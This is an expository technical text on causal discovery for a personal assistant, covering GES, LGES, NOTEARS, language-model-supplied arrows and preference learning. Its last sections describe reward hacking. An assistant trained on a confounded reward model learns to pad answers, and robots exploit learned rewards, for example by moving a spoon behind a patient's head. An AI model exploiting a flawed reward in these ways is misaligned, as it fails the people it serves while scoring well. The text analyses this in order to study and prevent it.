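Ejaz and Bareinboim generated 100 datasets of 1,000 records each. Adding the true line gave the highest score in 69% of them. In the other 31%, the highest score came from adding a false line from X<sub>1</sub> to Y to the version with Y → Z. GES would add the false line in those cases and might never remove it.

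The drop in score when Z already points to Y indicates that X<sub>1</sub> and Y are conditionally independent. Their method, LGES, uses such drops to decide which variables not to join. Under its conservative rule, the search does not join two variables at a given step if any way of joining them lowers the score. Nobody has proved that this rule always leads to the right class with enough data. A milder "safe" rule, which checks each pair in only one DAG from the current class, has that guarantee but was less accurate in most of the simulations.

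In simulations with 10,000 records and about two lines per variable, LGES with the conservative rule made up to half as many errors as GES and ran up to ten times faster. It made about 30 errors on graphs with 150 variables and about 300 lines. Results on smaller datasets are more relevant to an assistant with one user. The table shows the average number of missing, surplus or wrongly directed lines, with LGES using the conservative rule.

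| Variables | PC, 500 records | GES, 500 | LGES, 500 | PC, 1,000 records | GES, 1,000 | LGES, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 36.4 | 65.7 | 65.6 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 20.5 | 32.4 | 22.3 | 17.5 | 25.1 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 47.0 | 100.9 | 75.2 | 40.6 | 76.7 | 53.4 |

With 500 records, PC made the fewest errors at every graph size, though its lead at ten variables was small. All three methods did surprisingly poorly with 25 variables and 500 records, worse than PC and LGES did with 50 variables. With 1,000 records, LGES did best except on the largest graphs. The methods also made different kinds of errors. With ten variables and 500 records, PC missed an average of 3.4 true lines and added 2.8 false ones, while GES missed 1.5 and added 4.9.

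Whichever method the assistant used, a graph of about 20 lines with about nine errors would be a poor basis for advice. Collecting 500 daily records also takes more than 16 months.

### Adding experiments and prior beliefs

LGES can also direct lines that no amount of observational data could direct, if somebody has set one of the two variables from outside. Suppose a coin flip decides which nights have a late chat, giving 50 nights with one and 50 without. If late chats cause trouble sleeping, the user sleeps badly on 60% of the chat nights and 20% of the others. Using late chat to predict trouble sleeping then raises the score by 6.3 log units, so the procedure draws late chat → trouble sleeping. If trouble sleeping causes late chats, it has no effect on them here because the coin decides, and the user sleeps badly on 36% of both kinds of night. Late chat then doesn't help predict trouble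 sleeping, and adding an arrow from it lowers the score by 2.3, so the procedure draws trouble sleeping → late chat.

With the conservative rule, this procedure was about as accurate in simulations as an older method for experimental data, and up to ten times faster. But it directs only lines that are still undirected. If the earlier search had drawn the false collider noise → trouble sleeping ← late chat, the procedure would leave it in place even though the experiment contradicted it. Ejaz and Bareinboim list using experimental data only after the search as a limitation, and suggest using it during the search.

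People often have beliefs about the graph before they see any data. The search can start from a graph that already contains the believed arrows, but the delete phase may then fail to remove the wrong ones. LGES instead uses the beliefs to decide which pairs to try first, and adds an arrow only if doing so raises the score. With enough data, LGES with the safe rule finds the right class even if every belief is wrong.

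Ejaz and Bareinboim tested this on graphs of up to 50 variables with 1,000 records, supplying half as many believed arrows as the true graph had. When at least three quarters of the believed arrows were right, starting the search from them worked marginally better than trying them first. Even then, the beliefs mainly saved time and only slightly improved accuracy. When half or fewer were right, trying them first was safer, but the conservative version of LGES did better with no beliefs. These results are a reason for caution about believed arrows from any source, including a language model.

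### When every graph has a score

An analyst who doesn't know the true graph can still rule out a failed search by using few enough variables to score every graph. One person learning causal inference did this and kept a public diary of the results.

The diarist invented a simple life and generated 10,000 days of it. Mood is social on half the days, a friend is free on 40%, and the weather is sunny on 60%, rainy on 30% and snowy on 10%. If the mood is social and a friend is free, they ski in snow and picnic in sun. On all other days, the diarist reads. Mood also affects whether there is music, and weather affects whether the diarist wants a sweater. The true graph has six variables and five arrows, three of which point to the activity.

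At first, the activity followed these rules exactly, so many combinations never occurred, and the analysis favored graphs in which skiing causes snow. The diarist then made the activity break the rules on 10% of days. The four best graphs were now the true one and its three equivalents, in which music affects mood, the sweater affects the weather, or both. Those reversals are unavoidable. But the fifth graph, in which skiing still caused snow, was only 0.43 log units behind the best, odds of about 1.5 to 1. In that graph, the activity affected the weather, the mood and whether a friend was free.

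The fifth graph connects every pair among activity, mood, friend and weather. It can reproduce any pattern among these four variables, so it fits at least as well as the true graph and can score worse only because it is more complex. It needs seven more numbers than the true graph. With 10,000 records, BIC would have subtracted about 32 log units for them, easily enough to reject the graph.

The diarist used a Bayesian score, which averages the fit over a prior on the graph's probabilities. The diary's scores are consistent with a prior that gives every outcome a weight of one. Such a prior treats every set of probabilities as equally likely, so little of it lies near the extremes. The true graph needs twelve extreme distributions, because in each combination of mood, friend and weather, one activity has a probability of 90% and the other two have 5% each. By a rough calculation, this prior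 shrinks the true graph's advantage from 32 log units to about 3. A graph with seven spare numbers gains about that much by fitting chance patterns, so the two graphs score almost the same.

The diarist then lowered the prior weight, which increased the penalty for extra arrows. The four correct graphs now scored more than 6 log units above the rest. The next-best graphs each had one false arrow, such as one between sweater and music, but all of them showed the weather affecting the activity.

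This result doesn't establish that the lower weight is right in general. The best graph's score fell by 72 log units, so if both runs used the same data, that data was far less probable under the new prior. The diarist could tell the change had helped only because the correct answer was already known, and was unsure whether to use the setting on real data. Collecting more records would be safer. Ten times as many would widen the gap by about 8 log units without any change to the prior. If too few records are available, an analyst can rescore the leading graphs under several priors and distrust any arrow that changes direction between them.

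A graph can also win by a wide margin and still be wrong. On five variables from a real diabetes dataset, the diarist's best graph beat the runner-up by 11 log units, or more than 60,000 to 1. But it contained nine of the ten possible arrows, and the diarist saw no convincing causal story in it. Such odds compare only the graphs that were scored, and all of those may be wrong if an unmeasured variable affects several of the measured ones.

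Ejaz and Bareinboim found something similar in data on 11 proteins and lipids in cells. GES and both versions of LGES returned the same graph, which lacked 9 of the 17 lines in the reference graph that biologists use. When different searches agree on a poor graph, the problem is more likely to lie in the data and the assumptions behind the score than in the search.

### NOTEARS and the units of measurement

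NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaced the step-by-step search with continuous optimization. It gives every possible arrow a weight and adjusts all the weights together, as in training a neural network. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) writes out the quantity it minimizes:

(1/2n) × ‖X − XW‖² + λ × ‖W‖₁, subject to h(W) = 0

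X is the data and W is the matrix of weights. The first term is the squared error when each variable is predicted from its direct causes. The second term is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which discourages extra arrows. The function h is smooth and equals zero only if the graph has no loops. In practice the program stops when h is very small, so the result may still contain a loop that someone has to remove.

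NOTEARS did very well on simulated data, even where theory gave no reason to expect it to find the arrows' directions. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, traced much of this success to the scale of the variables. With two variables, the squared error is lowest when the arrow runs from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger.

Suppose a user's late chats have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the time they lie awake has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and their correlation is 0.4. Each then leaves 84% of the other's variance unexplained. The total squared error is the variance of the supposed cause plus the unexplained variance of the supposed effect.

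| Unit for time awake | Late chat → time awake | Time awake → late chat |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 400 + 0.84 × 900 = 1,156 | 900 + 0.84 × 400 = 1,236 |
| Hours | 400 + 0.84 × 0.25 = 400.21 | 0.25 + 0.84 × 400 = 336.25 |

The search picks the arrow with the lower error, so the arrow runs from late chats to lying awake if the assistant records time awake in minutes, and the other way if it records hours. BIC adds the logarithms of the variances instead, so both directions score the same in either unit.

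In simulations the shortcut tends to give the right answer, because each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise. Reisach and colleagues measured this with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower variance to a higher one. Chance level is 0.5, and the average in their simulations, which followed common practice, was above 0.94. They then wrote a deliberately crude method that sorts the variables by variance and predicts each from those before it, and found that it matched NOTEARS.

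Standardizing the data, which gives every variable the same variance, made NOTEARS perform far worse. PC and GES do not depend on scale. In a real protein dataset, varsortability was only 0.57. But standardizing does not remove every clue to causal direction from simulated data. In a simulated chain, correlations between neighboring variables tend to grow stronger toward the end, so a method could still guess the direction better than chance.

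Researchers disagree about what went wrong. In *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024), Deng, Bello and colleagues blame the squared error, and they cite *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (2023) as evidence that varsortability may not explain the drop after standardization. They proved that for linear models with normal noise, a likelihood score with a suitable penalty does not depend on units, and that under faithfulness its best-scoring graphs all belong to the true equivalence class. But a program still has to find those graphs. Reisach and colleagues had tested GOLEM, a related method with a likelihood score. One version of it improved after standardization but still did not recover the true class.

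Work from 2026 confirms that the scale of the variables matters, though how much depends on the task. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) reports that continuous methods and sorting by variance both beat PC and GES on raw simulated data. After rescaling, sorting by variance did worst on graphs of 20 variables, while the results of PC and GES did not change. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) suggests that scale also explains the uneven results of DAGMA, a successor to NOTEARS.

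*Composable Causality* (2026) tested a version of NOTEARS for time series. Standardizing the data lowered the method's F1 score, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, from 0.99 to 0.82. The score for sorting by variance fell from 0.93 to 0.81. A random order scored 0.79, so the NOTEARS version kept only a small lead over it after standardization. In these graphs, only one to three of the four to eight arrows were open to the shortcut.

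Some new methods are still tested on unstandardized data. *Structurally Separated DAG Learning with Multi-Scale Normalized Closure* (Feng and Yan, 2026) reports improvements over DAGMA on denser graphs in simulations of this kind. Those gains may not carry over to a user's records, where the choice of units, such as minutes or hours, is arbitrary.

*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) proposes that researchers could openly state the link between variance and causal order as an assumption, and cites evidence that the link holds in some real data. It also notes that researchers often know when each variable was measured, so it may be artificial to make methods find the order without that knowledge. An assistant's log usually has timestamps. If it records a chat at eleven and the user lies awake at two, lying awake can't have caused the chat that night, whatever units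 the variables are measured in.

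## Taking arrows from a language model

An assistant can also ask a language model which way an arrow points. The model needs only names such as "late chat" and "trouble sleeping", and it will give an answer even where the user's records fit both directions. Researchers use such answers in three ways:

- **Directing one pair:** the model reads two names and picks the cause.
- **Drafting a whole graph:** the model reads a list of variables, usually with descriptions, and returns all the arrows it finds plausible.
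- **Guiding an algorithm:** a method such as PC or GES treats the model's answers as constraints or prior beliefs. *Integrating Large Language Model for Improved Causal Discovery* (2023) lists four common constraints: an arrow must exist, an arrow must not exist, one variable comes before another, or one variable leads to another by some route.

### Recall and inference

In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models were highly accurate on the Tübingen pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of variables, each with a recorded cause and effect. *Causal Parrots* (2023) objected that this accuracy does not show that the models can infer causes, especially when they never see the data. It also quoted the collection's creators, who do not guarantee that every recorded direction is right. A model can get these pairs right by recalling text that contains the answer, which is still useful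 to an assistant if the answer is true of the user.

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a test where recall does not help. In each question, the model must judge whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations and independences among two to six lettered variables, assuming no hidden variables. The claim is valid only if it holds in every DAG in the Markov equivalence class. "C causes B" therefore follows if the independences show that B is a collider between A and C, but not if they fit a chain or a fork.

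Seventeen models did little better than guessing. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29 out of 100, and random answers scored 20. After training on about 200,000 of these questions, the best model reached 95. But its score fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the claims, and to 68 when they renamed the variables with letters from the end of the alphabet.

Those scores come from 2023 models. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that reasoning models such as o3-mini, which work through intermediate steps before answering, do better. The task is also mechanical, so an assistant that can run code can use the PC algorithm instead. It is harder to determine whether arrows based on what a model has learned about the world are reliable.

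### How well models judge direct arrows

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. For every ordered pair of variables in six published causal graphs, they asked whether the first directly causes the second, and requested a yes-or-no answer with a confidence rating from 0 to 100. They worded the question in five ways. One gave only the variables' names and the subject area, and another added definitions. The other three asked for brief reasoning, supplied five solved examples, or did both. The study used about 2.5 million queries.

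The table shows precision (the share of the model's arrows that are in the published graph) and recall (the share of the published arrows that the model found). Small models have up to 14 billion parameters and large ones at least 31 billion.

| Graph | Precision, small | Precision, large | Recall, small | Recall, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM (lung disease) | 42% | 61% | 71% | 83% |
| River Status | 20% | 22% | 59% | 60% |
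| COVID | 26% | 41% | 44% | 55% |
| Coal Gasifier | 5% | 7% | 43% | 51% |
| Hepar2 (liver disease) | 6% | 9% | 55% | 59% |
| Munin1 (nerves and muscles) | 2% | 2% | 47% | 48% |

The models answered yes far too often. Precision is lowest on the largest graphs because true arrows make up a tiny share of the possible ones. Suppose a user's graph has 20 variables and 20 arrows. At rates similar to those in the study, a model would answer yes for half of the true arrows and 29% of the other 360 ordered pairs, so it would draw 10 true arrows and about 104 false ones.

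Some kinds of false arrow were more common than others. When asked whether A directly affects B, the models answered yes 36% of the time if the published graph contained only the opposite arrow, 40% if A affected B only through other variables, and 28% for all remaining pairs. More than 80% of the queries came from Munin1, whose 186 variables all have code-like names, so these percentages mostly reflect that graph. But false arrows were more common for indirect pairs than for the remaining pairs on all six graphs, and more common for reversed pairs on five.

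Language models often identify that two things are causally related but not how. For the chain noise → trouble sleeping → tiredness, a model might add a direct arrow from noise to tiredness. *Integrating Large Language Model for Improved Causal Discovery* avoids this error by interpreting a model's answer "A causes B" as "A leads to B, directly or indirectly". This does not help if the model gets the direction wrong.

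Asking in one question whether an arrow exists and which way it points did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues had four of the models choose between A → B, B → A and no direct arrow. Llama-3.3-70B's average recall over four graphs rose from 8% to 80%, but it added so many false arrows that its graphs became much less accurate. On Munin1, it found none of the true arrows that ran from the second variable in the question to the first. An assistant should therefore ask about each pair in both orders and distrust an answer that changes with the order.

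### Confidence and agreement

The models' stated confidence was of little use for deciding which arrows an assistant should keep. Of the false arrows that reversed a true one, 85% had a stated confidence of at least 80. Kumar and colleagues also measured how often a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance.

| Source of confidence | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
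| The number the model states | 36% | 45% |
| The model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" | 61% | 58% |
| Agreement across the five wordings | 66% | 77% |
| Agreement across models | 69% | 70% |

The stated numbers were worse than chance. Agreement was more informative and matched the actual share of correct answers more closely. On a calibration measure where zero is perfect, the two kinds of agreement scored between 0.016 and 0.038, while the other two sources scored above 0.2. But with only six graphs, the differences were not statistically significant.

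Keeping only the arrows that large models gave under at least four of the five wordings removed 45% of the arrows from their graphs and raised precision from 25% to 33%, so two thirds of the remaining arrows were still false. No wording was best throughout. Solved examples and reasoning often raised recall more than precision, and using both produced the largest number of high-confidence false arrows.

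The study included no frontier model, so its error rates may not apply to the strongest assistants of late 2026. Larger models did better on the COVID graph, but only slightly better on the hardest graphs. Each published graph reflects one group's judgement of what counts as a direct cause, so some of the arrows scored as false may be defensible.

### Remembered graphs

The largest models did best on AsiaM, a version of a textbook network, but five of the 12 models may have seen that graph in training. Given only the graph's source and subject, those five could list nearly all of its variables. Llama-3.3-70B then reproduced the graph with one error.

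Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, argue that such memorization undermines much of the earlier evidence. They gave models such as GPT-4 parts of well-known benchmarks and asked for the rest. They obtained every variable in three of six networks from the dataset's name alone, a result that reasoning could hardly produce. When they also supplied the list of variables, they obtained every arrow in the three smallest networks, Asia, Cancer and Earthquake. The second result is weaker evidence of memorization, because anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer can draw some of those arrows without having seen the graph.

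Their remedy is to use causal graphs that scientists published after a model's training data ended. They collected two about COVID-19, one about Alzheimer's disease and one about bus delays in Sweden. Groups of experts had agreed on the medical graphs, and the researchers simulated data from those graphs. They had real data for the buses, but experts had marked only some arrows as required or forbidden. The table gives F1 scores on the three smaller graphs, each with 11 variables.

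| Method | COVID-19, lungs | Alzheimer's | Swedish buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC on the data | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Model, one pair at a time | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Model, whole graph | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| PC guided by the model's graph | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The whole-graph method had scored 0.93 on Asia, so a developer who had seen only that result would expect far too much of the method. On the fourth graph, with 63 variables, no method scored above 0.07. Combining the language model with the data gave the best results on all three graphs in the table, even though the combined method crudely kept every line the language model proposed, whatever the independence tests found.

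In *DMCD*, KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization in their own system and found no sign of it. DMCD, a system from the company Causify AI, has GPT-5.2 draft a graph from the variables' descriptions. It then runs independence tests and returns any conflicts to GPT-5.2, which decides what to revise. On six weather and ecosystem variables, DMCD had an F1 score of 0.75, against 0.50 for the best statistical method. On data from computer monitoring, it scored between 0.42 and 0.82 and beat every rival, sometimes narrowly. On a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables, it scored only 0.21, though the best rival scored 0.18.

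Their checks for memorization were as follows:

- They asked GPT-5.2 to complete a distinctive sentence from each benchmark's paper. It invented a wrong ending every time.
- They described each dataset's variables and asked which paper had used them for causal discovery. It did not know, or named the wrong paper.
- For the chemical plant, they removed the descriptions and kept the neutral labels from the published graph. The score fell from 0.21 to 0.07, so the system had not simply recalled the labeled graph.
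- For the other datasets, they replaced the variables' names with neutral labels, reworded the descriptions and removed the dataset's name. The weather score was 0.79, about the same as before. Scores on one set of computer data fell, from 0.42 to 0.33 and from 0.61 to 0.49 in its two versions.

The last check is the most convincing because it keeps the meaning but removes the cues that would help a model recognize a benchmark. Its result does not contradict Srivastava and colleagues, who tested older graphs that had been copied far more widely. But experts drew the weather graph and some of the computer graphs, so a high score on those shows that GPT-5.2's answers match the experts' beliefs. An answer that matched an expert's mistake would also be scored as correct.

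### What a wrong belief does to the search

In the street-noise example, if both graphs started with equal odds, the true graph, in which trouble sleeping causes late chats, was about 4 times as likely as the false collider after 200 nights of records and 1,400 times as likely after 1,000. If a language model gives the false graph higher odds, those odds are multiplied by the odds from the data.

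| Model's probability for the false graph | Odds after 200 nights | Odds after 1,000 nights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 to 1 for the true graph | 1,400 to 1 for the true graph |
| 70% | 1.8 to 1 for the true graph | 600 to 1 for the true graph |
| 95% | 4.5 to 1 for the false graph | 74 to 1 for the true graph |
| 100% | false graph certain | false graph certain |

A mistaken belief does little harm if it is weak. An overconfident one does harm until enough data accumulate to correct it, and no amount of data can correct one that the algorithm treats as certain. The models in Kumar and colleagues' study usually gave their false arrows high confidence scores, so an assistant should not copy those scores into a prior.

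Priors from a language model can help when the model is usually right. *Large Language Models are Effective Priors for Causal Graph Discovery* (2024) found that such priors improved results on common-sense benchmarks, especially for the direction of arrows. It is hard to build a search that discards a wrong prior when the data contradict it. LGES does this by using priors only to choose which pairs of variables to try first.

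Sundararaman, Girdhar and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Not Bind*, show how another natural design fails. It concerns methods like NOTEARS. Suppose a language model has wrongly ruled out trouble sleeping → late chat. The program proceeds in rounds:

1. It adjusts the weights to fit the data, with a penalty on the forbidden arrow.
2. It calculates how much worse the fit would be if the forbidden arrow vanished.
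3. If the loss would be large, it relaxes the penalty. If not, it tightens it.
4. Either way, it increases the strength of future tightening by 5%.

The check in step 2 comes too late, because the penalty has already shrunk the arrow to almost nothing. Removing it then barely worsens the fit to the data, so the program treats it as unnecessary. The opposite arrow, late chat → trouble sleeping, carries no penalty and can explain the same correlation.

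In a demonstration with two variables, the weight of the true arrow fell from 0.55 to about zero within 14 rounds, while the weight of the opposite arrow grew to 0.55. Making the check more lenient did not help. At the most lenient setting, the program relaxed the penalty in 24 of 40 rounds, but by then the reversed arrow already fitted the data.

Sundararaman and colleagues repeated this on simulated graphs of 4 to 32 variables, with 500 records each and one true arrow wrongly forbidden. With a program that fits correlations, that arrow ended below a tenth of its proper weight in 87% to 97% of trials, depending on the size of the graph. The range was 53% to 91% with the squared error that NOTEARS uses, and 96% to 100% with a likelihood score.

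They then built a version that lets the forbidden arrow recover briefly before each check. When the program fitted covariances, which keep the variables' scales, this version found the arrow in 25% of trials, up from 20%. The opposite arrow still appeared in 41%. The paper's abstract describes the improvement as "27 to 52 times more often", but 27 and 52 are the numbers of trials, out of 768 for each way of fitting, in which only the new version succeeded.

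Two features of the experiment limit how far the percentages generalize. Sundararaman and colleagues devised the relaxation rule themselves, as the obvious way to let data overrule a belief, rather than taking it from existing software. They also forbade only arrows that can be reversed without leaving the Markov equivalence class, so independences in the data could never have revealed the correct direction. That left only the variances as a clue, which works if every variable has equally strong noise. When the noise differed, the squared-error and likelihood scores favored the wrong direction on average. A user's records mix minutes, ratings and counts, so equal noise is unlikely.

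They advise fitting the graph without the constraint first. If the forbidden arrow appears with a substantial weight, somebody should reconsider the belief that ruled it out before applying the penalty, which would erase the evidence.

### Should models supply arrows at all?

Zheng and colleagues argue that language models should not add anything to the causal graph. If a model adds an arrow, a direction or a prior, they say, nobody can later tell whether the result came from the user's data, the training text, the wording of the prompt or an invented mechanism. In their system, causal-learn+, agents may summarize the data, explain each method's assumptions, run the chosen algorithm and help interpret its output, but only explicit algorithms determine the lines and arrowheads. Background knowledge can enter as a constraint only if a user or expert approves it. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality,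 and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) took a similar position a year earlier.

This rule lowers accuracy if the language model's suggestions are good, as the results of Srivastava and colleagues indicate they sometimes are. If the person approving the arrows accepts every suggestion, the same arrows will get in as without the rule, although the record will at least show where they came from.

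Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, instead treat the language model as a fallible expert. Their method uses formal argumentation, in which contradictory claims cannot all be accepted. Independence tests supply most of the claims, which are ranked by strength. If no DAG fits all of them, the program drops the weakest claims until a DAG fits the rest. In their example, the tests indicate that education and race are independent both overall and among people with the same occupation. Since education and race both affect occupation, the second finding is wrong. It also conflicts with the other tests, so the program discards it and recovers the true graph.

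The language model is given only the variables' names and descriptions. Li and Russo ask it five times which arrows the graph should and should not contain, and keep only the answers it gives all five times. These answers can set the direction of a line that the tests left in place, but they cannot add a new line.

The test used 54 random graphs whose arrows came from causal claims on the web. The model's answers raised the average F1 score from 0.67 to 0.81 with five variables, but only from 0.63 to 0.65 with fifteen. These gains may be inflated because another language model wrote the descriptions with access to the true graph, although it was instructed not to state the links. The test also treats the web claims as the right answer, which favors a model trained on web text.

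The method is less open to correction than its design suggests. The program treats any unanimous direction as certain and resolves conflicts by dropping more test results. When the model's answers were poor and the tests were good, adding the answers lowered the F1 score by an average of 0.12. Li and Russo acknowledge the problem and plan to weight the model's claims so that strong tests can override them.

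### What is typical and what is true of this user

All these benchmarks test general causal claims. Suppose that late chats and bad nights go together for 100 users, and that the chats cause the bad nights for 70 of them while the bad nights cause the chats for the other 30. A model that has learned this perfectly will pick the first direction for everyone. It will be wrong about 30 users, and asking it five times in different words will not reveal which ones, because it will give the same answer each time. Agreement among the answers is evidence of what the model has learned about people in general, but the answer can still be wrong for a particular user.

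The model needs information about the user to do better. *InsightFlow* (Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues, 2026) gave a small model, Llama-3 8B, the transcripts of 46 first therapy sessions. The model listed each patient's problems, their triggers, older vulnerabilities and whatever kept the problems going, then judged pair by pair which caused which. Two clinicians drew their own causal graphs for each session.

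The model's graphs scored 0.38 and 0.43 against the two clinicians' graphs on a measure of similarity in overall shape, where 1 means identical. The clinicians' graphs scored 0.45 against each other. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model falls within the normal range of human disagreement. In one half of the sessions, though, the clinicians agreed with each other noticeably more (0.53) than with the model (0.36 and 0.40). The measure also does not account for what the variables are. A second measure compared the wording of linked pairs and gave similar scores for model and clinicians, but reversing an arrow may barely change the score, since both directions use the same words.

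The model's graphs contained an average of 1.06 triangles, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 in the clinicians' graphs, which tended to form chains. The model would be expected to produce extra triangles if, like the models in Kumar and colleagues' study, it added direct arrows between variables that affect each other only through a third. Experts who rated the graphs agreed barely more than they would by chance, so we can't tell from the ratings which graphs were better. No one tested whether an arrow was right by changing something in a patient's life. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (Ong, Arnaout and colleagues, 2025) also uses therapy transcripts.

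A transcript contains the user's own explanations, which a model can mistake for causes. If a user says "I can't sleep because we talk so late," the model may simply repeat that arrow from late conversations to poor sleep.

Yang and Rahmani (2025), in *Personalized Causal Graph Reasoning for LLMs*, give a causal graph to the language model instead of taking one from it. They report that language models struggle to interpret one person's data when many factors are involved, so they first derive a graph from that person's records. The model then uses the graph to recommend foods that should lower the person's blood sugar. They estimate that the recommendations worked better than those of an earlier method, but they calculated the foods' effects counterfactually, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on their causal assumptions.

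## Learning what causes a person's preferences

An assistant that recommends foods to lower blood sugar has a goal from the start, but more often an assistant has to learn what the user wants. Developers usually begin by showing people two answers to the same question and recording which one they pick. They use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

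Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>)

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises A's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer to one question would leave the probabilities unchanged.

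### When length stands in for accuracy

Suppose a user always picks the more accurate answer and doesn't care about length. Answers that draw on more research tend to be longer and more accurate, so the causal graph is length ← research → accuracy → choice. In the training data, the longer answer is the more accurate one in 900 of 1,000 pairs. The reward model can measure length exactly, but it correctly identifies the more accurate answer only 80% of the time, whichever answer is longer.

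| More accurate answer | Model's accuracy estimate | Pairs in training | Pairs later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer one | Right | 720 | 240 |
| The longer one | Wrong | 180 | 60 |
| The shorter one | Right | 80 | 560 |
| The shorter one | Wrong | 20 | 140 |

In training, length predicts 900 of the 1,000 choices and the accuracy estimate predicts 800. Combining them doesn't help, because when they disagree, length is right in 180 pairs and the accuracy estimate in 80. The best rule therefore always follows length, and it would again predict 90% of choices in a test on new pairs from the same source.

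If the developer then trains the assistant to raise its score, the assistant will learn to pad its answers. In the last column, the longer answer is more accurate in only 300 pairs. Length now predicts 30% of the user's choices, while the accuracy estimate would still predict 80%. The physicist who proposed a causal model of preferences hoped to prevent this kind of failure.

### High test accuracy, failed tasks

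*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of the problem. It used three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers knew the true reward for each task, so they could check what a reward model had learned.

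The researchers recorded movements of varying quality, labeled 52,326 pairs according to the true reward, and trained a reward model on the labels. They then trained one robot to maximize the learned reward and another to maximize the true one.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
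| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The robots' training was not at fault. On the reaching task, the failing robot scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the competent one scored 3.4, so training had produced a robot that scored highly on that reward.

In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. The reward model learned to give higher reward to a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching data, fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

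Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- **Distractor features:** joint angles and speeds do not affect the true reward for reaching. Removing them from the reward model's input greatly improved the robot's performance. Removing distractors did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature, the spoon's position, was a real cause that the model had used wrongly.
- **Noisy choices:** when the simulated user made errors, test accuracy stayed high but performance fell sharply. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data led to worse behavior than models with 98.5%.
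- **Hidden causes:** when the reward model could not observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so it was the reward model that needed this information.

The labels came from formulas, and human choices may contain other kinds of error. But the result shows that high accuracy on held-out choices is weak evidence that a reward model has found the causes of those choices. With a real user, nobody has the true reward to compare the model with.

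### Choices as experiments

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out when a reward model's predictions have a causal meaning. They treat a question and its two answers as a treatment, as in a drug trial, and the person's choice as the outcome. Everyone has a potential choice for every possible question and pair of answers, but the data contain only the choices people actually made. Three assumptions let a model fill in the rest:

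- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the person's potential choice for the texts they saw.
- **No confounding:** nothing unrecorded affects both which texts a person sees and which answer they prefer.
- **Positivity:** every combination of question and answers has some chance of appearing.

Under these assumptions, the share of people who choose an answer in the data equals the share who would choose it if an experimenter assigned the texts. But no dataset can cover every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add the assumption that a limited set of features, such as topic, tone and truthfulness, captures everything about the texts that affects the choice. Positivity then has to hold only for combinations of features. Even this can fail, because some combinations are rare, such as an answer that is both complete and short.

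They tested what happens when two features nearly always go together. They used answers already rated for truthfulness and instruction following, and defined a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following. They varied how strongly the difference in truthfulness between the two answers in a pair correlated with the difference in instruction following, and trained reward models on 15,000 pairs at each of four correlations, without showing the models the ratings. The table also gives the approximate share of training pairs in which one answer is better on one feature and worse on the other, calculated with their formula for normally distributed features.

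| Correlation in training | Pairs where the features conflict | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the features conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Only pairs in which the features conflict show how much each feature matters, and these pairs become rare as the correlation between the features rises. Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changes, so an ordinary test would miss most of the damage. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

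### When users write the questions

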